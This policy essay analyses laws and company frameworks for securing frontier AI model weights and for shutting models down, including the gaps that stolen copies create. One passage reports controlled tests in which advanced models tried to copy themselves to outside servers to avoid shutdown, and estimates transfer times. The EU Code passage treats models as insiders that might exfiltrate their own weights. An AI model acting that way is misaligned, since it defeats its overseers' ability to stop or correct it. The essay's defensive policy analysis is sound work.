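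A foreign intelligence service that keeps its copy secret does not meet the second condition, because it offers the model to nobody. A criminal group that sells access meets that condition but would struggle to earn $500 million a year. At $5 per million tokens, it would have to sell 100 trillion tokens a year, the full output of more than 300 servers at the speed in the earlier example. If someone posts the weights publicly, the bill exempts people who run them only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

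The FRONTIER Act comes closer. Unless it states otherwise, an order under the Act also applies to any model made by changing the original weights, including by fine-tuning or compressing them. A thief could not escape this definition by training away the model's refusals. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. A thief or a buyer of stolen weights acts against the developer, so the order would cover the stolen model without binding the person who runs it.

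European law has a similar gap. The Commission addresses its request to the model's provider, and its guidelines count someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. National authorities can order companies to withdraw AI products that present a risk, which would help if a European firm openly sold a product built on stolen weights.

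### What could still reach a stolen copy

A cooperative cloud company can stop a stolen copy running on one of its rented servers as quickly as a developer can stop its own copy. The Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security no power to order this, because renting out a server is not operating or offering the model. Most large cloud companies would probably act on a call from the FBI anyway. But it is difficult to find the right server, and to find the next one if the thief moves the copy. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief can move a terabyte to another provider in about 13 minutes.

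OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security duties for developers and for inference providers, the services that host and run models. If those duties included stopping a stolen model on request, officials would have a clear procedure for shutting it down in more of the places it might run. A thief could still rent a bare server and run the model without such a service.

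In extraordinary circumstances, an American judge can also use the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 to stop a trade secret from spreading, by ordering marshals to seize property without warning its holder. This works well for a stolen disk, but the developer has to tell the judge what to seize and, as far as it can, where it is.

The police can sometimes delete files remotely. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed Chinese spyware from about 4,200 American computers under court warrants. This worked because the spyware regularly contacted a server that French police could use, and had a built-in command to delete itself. A file of weights doesn't contact a server, so the police would have to find each copy some other way.

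A complete recall becomes less likely as more people get copies of the model. If ten people hold one copy each and the police have an 80 percent chance of finding and seizing each copy, the chance that they get all ten is about 11 percent. Seizing only some of the copies still helps, because fewer copies mean fewer attacks, but anyone who still has a copy can make more.

These remedies mostly don't work in a country that won't cooperate. A state running a stolen copy in its own data centre would ignore an American court and keep backups. The United States could try to sabotage the data centre or threaten retaliation, but officials would then have to decide whether to risk a conflict, and a shutdown statute is little help with that decision.

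### When a shutdown helps the attacker

A shutdown can do harm if defenders lose access to a model while an attacker keeps using a stolen copy. This is more than a theoretical problem under the wording of the Kill Switch Act, which covers a system because of the computing power used to develop it and therefore also covers a stolen copy.

Suppose a gang uses a stolen copy of a model to attack a chain of hospitals and does $100 million in damage. The developer didn't intend that, so the Secretary could plausibly find that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary could then give orders only to "the covered entity at issue", which would presumably be the developer. A shutdown order would turn off the developer's model for the hospitals' security teams but leave the gang's copy running.

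A sensible Secretary wouldn't do this knowingly, and the bill requires any order to be proportionate. But in the first hours officials may not know whether the attacker used an account or a stolen copy, and shutting down the hosted model may be their quickest option. A hostile state could exploit this by attacking with a stolen copy, leaving evidence of which model it had used, and waiting for Washington to switch off the version that American defenders relied on.

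Shutting down the developer's service does not reduce the damage from stolen copies, and it takes away a tool that defenders could use to prevent that damage. Such damage is therefore a reason to keep the service running for defenders.

Ordinary customers also lose access to the model in a shutdown, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that rely on one. The harm could be much greater in critical infrastructure because AI is rapidly becoming part of its core functions, as Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026). An electricity company that has built a model into its operations may need a backup before it can safely lose the model. The Kill Switch Act does require the agency to consider this risk when it writes the rules.

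Both American bills allow a better response than a full shutdown. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend only suspicious accounts. A FRONTIER Act order could apply only to certain people, uses or channels of access. If officials suspected a theft, they could cut off anonymous users and keep the model available to vetted hospitals, utilities and software maintainers. A list of trusted institutions agreed in advance would also be useful here.

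A partial order is less suitable if the model itself has started to behave dangerously, because a defender's copy could go wrong too. Shutting the model down for everyone may then be right, even though an attacker keeps a copy. That copy would have the same fault, and nobody would be obliged to monitor it or report an incident. Warning the public about the fault might protect people, but the attacker would also learn what to fix.

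### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the bill can reply that most emergencies will involve copies the developer controls, and the events of 2026 support this view. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models sent commands to other people's computers, but as far as anyone knows the models' weights did not move. Stopping the jobs at OpenAI would have left the agents without instructions. In June, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone known to be using them. A developer's service also runs on far more chips than most thieves could afford.

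Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues that no law guarantees that companies "can actually shut a system down when it malfunctions". That seems a good reason to pass some version of the bill. Being able to stop a faulty model is useful even if a foreign state also has the weights, just as a factory needs an emergency stop button even if a competitor has copied its machines.

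The reply works better for accidents than for deliberate attacks. A malfunction will usually occur first at the developer, which runs the newest version and the most copies. An attacker who expects a shutdown has good reason to get a private copy first. If theft became easy and routine, more of the serious attacks would come from copies that no order to the developer could stop, though the switch would remain just as useful for accidents.

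An accident could also put a copy of a model beyond its developer's control, just as a theft would. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. Over the 1-gigabit connection in the earlier example, only about 0.4 percent of a one-terabyte model would get out in 35 seconds, and a full copy would take about two hours. A fast switch could stop the transfer if someone noticed it before it finished.

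## Rules that require developers to protect weights

A shutdown order has no effect on a stolen copy of a model, so lawmakers have good reason to try to prevent the theft. Several rules now require developers to keep their weights secret, rather than just assuming they will. The rules differ in which thieves a developer must plan for and in who decides how much protection is enough.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI. All but one included security measures such as protecting weights. The exception was a transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. CSIS found the omission surprising, given how valuable weights are.

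### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed requirements. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

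A company that signs the Code must write a Security Goal stating which attackers it intends to stop. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires these to include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The company must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

The list doesn't mention states. The last phrase arguably covers them, since a company could hardly claim that it expects no foreign intelligence service to want a model like Mythos, but the company makes that judgement itself. A March 2025 draft set a minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final text only requires companies to report how far their measures align with standards or guidance such as RAND's.

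The Code is much more specific about the measures. A signatory must keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, and receive an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage. It must encrypt the weights in storage and decrypt them only for legitimate use and only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Where appropriate, it must also use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while a program is using it. This makes it harder for a thief to copy decrypted weights from memory.

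Companies must also run background checks on staff who might get access to unreleased weights, review permissions at least every six months, and limit how many people can bypass the protected interfaces. Insider threats under the Code include the models themselves, so companies must isolate models to stop them from copying their own weights out. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as its models become more capable.

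Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for these models, so a company that doesn't sign still has to protect its weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a company can demonstrate compliance in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a minimum standard of practice. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines since August 2026.

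Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes its Security Goal and all its protections. They may redact it only where national security law requires. European officials should therefore see details that the public can't, such as the caveats Anthropic redacted from its August report. But the report is due only when a model goes on the market, so officials may know little about the security of models that only the developer's staff use, which are probably the ones states want most.

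### When an open model is better

The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model if a more capable one is available for anyone to download. This is sensible in principle, since few thieves would steal a model worse than one they could download. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare models that are good at different things.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, overtook Fable 5 on a general index, but Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, may still have been better at hacking. If Anthropic went by the general index, it could stop protecting weights that a foreign hacking unit would still want. A safer interpretation would exempt a model only if open models surpass it in every dangerous ability.

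A public leak could also end a company's duty to protect a model's weights. The duty lasts until the weights are "publicly available for download" or securely deleted, and the Code doesn't specify who has to publish them. If a thief posted the best closed model, its developer would no longer have to guard it, which seems fair. But every company with a weaker closed model could arguably claim the exemption too.

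### California, New York and Congress

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) mostly requires companies to describe their security. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. They must then follow the framework.

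SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company could promise little, keep its promise and comply. An ambitious promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them, which would remove the advantage of promising less.

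New York's law has almost the same wording on weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it secures them. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

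A tougher early version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, required a plan for reducing the risk of unauthorised access or misuse "including by sophisticated actors". A first violation could have cost a developer 5 percent of what it had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and a later one 15 percent. CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals have failed and that those closer to what companies already do have become law.

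New York may still be able to set a higher standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended Act gives broad rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department already requires banks to use particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication. It might try to require particular controls for model weights too, although a developer could argue that a transparency law doesn't allow this.

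The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to describe in a framework how they secure "nonpublic" weights. "Nonpublic" is clearer than "unreleased" because a released model, such as Fable 5, can have secret weights. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks, and could use them to set a minimum level of weight security without another law.

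### A theft that nobody has to report

In California and New York, a developer has to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, or contributes to a catastrophe. If a company discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model, but nobody has been hurt, neither state's incident rule requires the company to tell anyone. If a gang used a stolen copy to take $500 million from a bank, that wouldn't trigger a report either, because property losses have to exceed $1 billion.

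This seems to be the worst gap in the state laws. Officials who don't know about a theft can't consider it when deciding who gets early access to a model or whether to shut one down. It may also be impossible to trace an injury to a secret copy.

The FRONTIER Act would treat the theft of model weights as an incident even if no one was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report the theft once it knew enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The FRONTIER Act's override of state reporting rules would therefore have been an improvement for stolen weights.

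### Company frameworks

Developers began making their own rules before governments did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Eleven of the policies covered weight security. Most set thresholds for dangerous abilities and require stronger protection for a model that crosses one, because its theft could do more harm.

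Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use weapons such as biological ones. If Anthropic could provide neither those protections nor adequate temporary ones, the policy required it to delete the weights and pause training of more capable models.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap with security goals, including the "moonshot" research. It argued that one company may be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone, and that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will set the pace of development.

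Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Version 3.0, which METR examined, recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. DeepMind recommends these levels for the whole field, because security at one developer achieves much less if a thief can take a similar model from another.

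Anthropic and DeepMind set different levels of security for similar dangers. For a model that helps with biological weapons, Anthropic wanted to stop organised criminal groups, while DeepMind's minimum was meant to stop opportunistic professionals. DeepMind may exceed this minimum, but the difference shows how much these levels depend on judgement.

| Rule | Attackers the developer must plan for | Does it set a level? |
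|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | outsiders other than states, insiders, and others the company expects | the company sets the goal, but the Code lists measures |
| California's SB 53 | internal or external parties, with no stated strength | no, the company discloses its practices and must follow them |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | the same | no, but a regulator can write rules |
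| FRONTIER Act, July text | no particular attacker | not in the text, but an official must set minimum requirements |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | most non-state attackers at ASL-3, stronger ones at higher levels | yes, with a promise to pause |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | much the same in current practice, with stronger attackers as a longer-term aim | company plans and industry recommendations, without the old promise to pause |
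| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | depends on the model's abilities, from SL2 to SL4 | yes, as a recommendation |

### When capability arrives before security

Delaying a release does not make up for weak security, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends. If a developer's next model will be too dangerous for its current security, the developer has to improve that security before training, postpone the training, or accept the risk.

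If Anthropic needed two years to reach SL4 and kept producing a new model every three months, roughly its pace in 2026, it would train eight models before the protection was ready. Under the old policy, it might have had to stop for most of that time while its competitors continued.

Anthropic's change to the policy is unsurprising, and disclosing it was better than claiming to meet a standard the company didn't meet. But if a company can drop a commitment when it becomes expensive, the commitment gives the public little protection when they need it most. This is the best argument for putting security levels in law, where a developer can't change them alone and its domestic competitors have to meet them too.

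### How much can a duty achieve?

Requiring developers to protect weights can make theft much harder, though it can't guarantee secrecy. In the earlier example, a criminal operation costing $1 million had a 25 percent chance of success, so criminals would spend an average of $4 million per stolen model. If better security cut that chance to 2 percent, the average would rise to $50 million, a tenth of the model's development cost and more than most gangs could afford.

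States would be harder to discourage. If each attempt cost $10 million and had a 5 percent chance of success, a state would spend an average of $200 million per successful theft. That is only 40 percent of the model's development cost, and a government that can't train such a model might gladly pay it.

The benefit also depends on how many developers improve their security. Suppose five companies have similar models and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is about 41 percent. If one company reduces its own risk to 1 percent, the chance falls only to 35 percent. If all five do, it falls to 5 percent. A company that improves alone still protects its own model, but the public benefits much more when its rivals improve too.

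A duty to secure weights does little to protect a version that has already been stolen. If a state steals the weights and keeps its copy secret, the developer may continue to pass audits and file accurate reports about its protections. If criminals sell copies, access logs kept under the duty may help investigators find out how the weights got out. After a public leak, there is little reason to guard that version, but the developer still needs to protect the next one from the same thief.

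### The case for requiring SL4 or SL5

Developers don't bear all the harm from a theft. A company whose weights are stolen loses some of its lead and reputation, but a hospital attacked with the stolen model may lose far more. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. The law often requires safety measures in such situations, as it does for nuclear plants and chemical factories.

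Requiring only SL3 would also be strange, because it doesn't cover attacks by states. If governments rely on secret weights for export controls or emergency shutdowns, they have good reason to require protection against states, the attackers most likely to defeat those controls.

Companies would need help to reach SL5. A government could warn them about current attacks, help vet staff, and test their defences with its own experienced hackers. Intelligence agencies know a lot about how foreign services recruit employees and tamper with equipment, and a private security team can't easily learn this alone.

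A law that required SL5 today would effectively ban frontier development, because no developer could comply. A more realistic law would require SL3 now, set a date for SL4, and reserve SL5 for the most dangerous models. Officials would have to check that developers reached each level before training the models that needed it, because a deadline tied to release would come too late.

### What it would cost

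Strong security would slow research because engineers would have to work on isolated networks, wait for approval before using some tools, and share less with colleagues. If this made development 20 percent slower, a developer would lose about 73 days in a year, which is most of the 93-day lead that the best closed models had over open ones in early December 2026. If better tools kept the slowdown to 5 percent, the developer would lose about 18 days.

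A developer could reasonably object that it would lose 73 days for certain to avoid a theft that might never happen. If it cared only about its lead over one foreign rival, and a theft would erase all 93 days of that lead, the protections would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft were above 78 percent. If the developer lost only 18 days, that threshold would fall to about 20 percent. The harm a stolen model could do to other people strengthens the case for security, but the calculation shows why making the protections less disruptive matters almost as much as requiring them.

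High security could also concentrate control over AI. A large company can spread the cost of guarded buildings and special hardware over billions of dollars in revenue, while a smaller competitor may have to stop developing frontier models. If companies depended on an intelligence agency to vet their staff, that agency might gain influence over whom they hire and what they build. Congress could limit that influence by separating the people who advise on security from those who decide which models a company may release.

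Outside researchers would also find it harder to study the models. To avoid this, the EU Code requires most signatories to give independent evaluators access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies can provide this access through an API or on their own premises, so evaluators don't need a copy of the weights. This is a good compromise, though each new means of access is another target for intruders.

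A strict mandate would also be hard to reconcile with open weights. The Code requires a company to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them, which it may do if it considers the risk acceptable. Requiring SL5 for one company's model would make little sense if another company published a model with the same dangerous abilities. A government that wanted to rely on secrecy would have to restrict publication as well, or accept that the protection would last only until an open model matched those abilities.

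### A determined state

Even intelligence agencies lose their secrets. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the NSA. In May 2017, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. The comparison with model weights is inexact, because an agency has to send hacking tools outside its network to use them, while a developer can keep its weights inside. But the NSA had far more experience with foreign spies than any AI company has.

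Protecting weights can still be worthwhile even if a state eventually steals them. A stolen model stays ahead of open models for perhaps three to ten months, so defences that delay the theft by a year protect that model for nearly all of its useful life. The delay is worth much less if the intruder then stays in the network and copies each new model as soon as training ends. Developers therefore need to search for intruders already inside their networks, and inspectors should test whether developers can find one.
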